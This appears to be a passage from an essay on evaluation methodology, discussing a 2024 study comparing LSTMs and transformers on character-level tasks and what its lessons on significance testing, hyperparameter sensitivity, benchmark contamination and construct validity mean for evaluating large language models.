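Wiemerslage, Gorman and von der Wense (2024), in *Quantifying the Hyperparameter Sensitivity of Neural Networks for Character-level Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks*, compared the transformer, the neural network design behind today's LLMs, with the LSTM, an older design that reads its input in sequence. The tasks were producing inflected words, such as *am* from *be*, and working out a word's pronunciation from its spelling. For each design and each of twelve datasets, they trained 200 networks with randomly chosen settings.

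Earlier researchers had found that transformers were better than LSTMs at tasks such as inflection and pronunciation. When Wiemerslage and colleagues tuned both equally, the LSTMs had higher average accuracy, scoring 95.6% against 94.4% on inflection and 94.3% against 93.9% on pronunciation. The best LSTMs for inflection were about three times as large as they had expected from earlier work, so the earlier researchers may have used LSTMs that were too small. Transformers were also easier to set up badly. On inflection, the 150th best LSTM out of 200 was, on average, 97% as accurate as the best one, but the 150th best transformer was only 75% as accurate as the best transformer.

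The study by Wiemerslage and colleagues doesn't establish that LSTMs are better by the standard of Gorman's 2019 paper, because it used one fixed split for each dataset, and most of the test sets had 1,000 words. The LSTM was ahead on seven of the twelve datasets, level on two and behind on three. It won by a single word in Catalan inflection and by a single word in Haida, where the test set had only 100 words. The large gap in Hungarian inflection, 91.3% against 86.2%, is harder to dismiss. The study does show that the transformer's earlier advantage depended on how much effort researchers had put into the alternative. The result is no evidence against transformers as the basis for LLMs, because both tasks involve very short sequences, where the transformer's ability to connect distant parts of a text is of little use.

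### What carries over to large language models

Nobody is going to train a frontier LLM twenty times on random splits, let alone 200 times with random settings, but some of Gorman's advice is easy to follow. McNemar's test requires only a record of which questions each system answered correctly, so anyone with two models' answers to the same benchmark can run it. Many LLM benchmarks are much smaller than a tagger's test set. On a benchmark with 200 questions, a lead of two percentage points is a difference of four questions.

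Wiemerslage and colleagues also suggest that researchers who adapt a large pretrained model to a new task should at least consider how much the results of that training depend on its settings. The wording of questions can have a similar effect. Kearns's Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2025), cites several studies in which paraphrasing a question, or changing the names in an arithmetic problem, drastically changed LLMs' scores. A company that tries many prompts for its own model but only one for a competitor's therefore repeats the mistake made with the LSTMs.

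Random splits work poorly for large language models, because shuffling the questions doesn't help if the model was trained on all of them. In that case, Søgaard's advice to collect new test sets is better than Gorman's. Researchers can sometimes detect the problem without access to the training data. Dhar and colleagues cite a method that compares how well a model predicts a benchmark in its published order and in shuffled orders. If it predicts the published order unusually well, it was probably trained on the file.

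The covering grammar is useful for fewer tasks. It worked because someone could list every acceptable way to read "3 cm", which can't be done for answers to a legal question. A similar check is possible where the output is in a form that software can check, as Lean checks proofs. For other tasks, a tester can still follow Zhang and colleagues by keeping a separate count of the errors that a user wouldn't notice.

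LLM benchmarks raise a further problem that mostly didn't arise in testing taggers. Psychologists call it construct validity, which means whether a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. A benchmark of mathematics questions is supposed to measure mathematical ability in general, whereas a tagging test only has to measure tagging. Kearns argues that researchers should treat benchmark scores as psychologists treat questionnaire answers, as noisy signs of an ability that nobody can observe directly. With enough benchmarks, the noise should average out.

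Larger models tend to do better at nearly everything, so a common ability inferred statistically from the scores mostly reflects model size. Kearns built a statistical model in which size influences several abilities, which in turn influence the scores, with some allowance for measurement error. Fitted to results from a public leaderboard, it predicted scores on benchmarks not used in the fitting more accurately than an existing method that relies on the relationship between size and performance.

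However, averaging only removes errors that are independent. If a developer's training text contained the questions from ten public mathematics benchmarks, all ten scores would be too high, and their average would be precise but also too high. Szymański and Gorman had the same problem on a small scale, with two collections that came mostly from the same newspaper.
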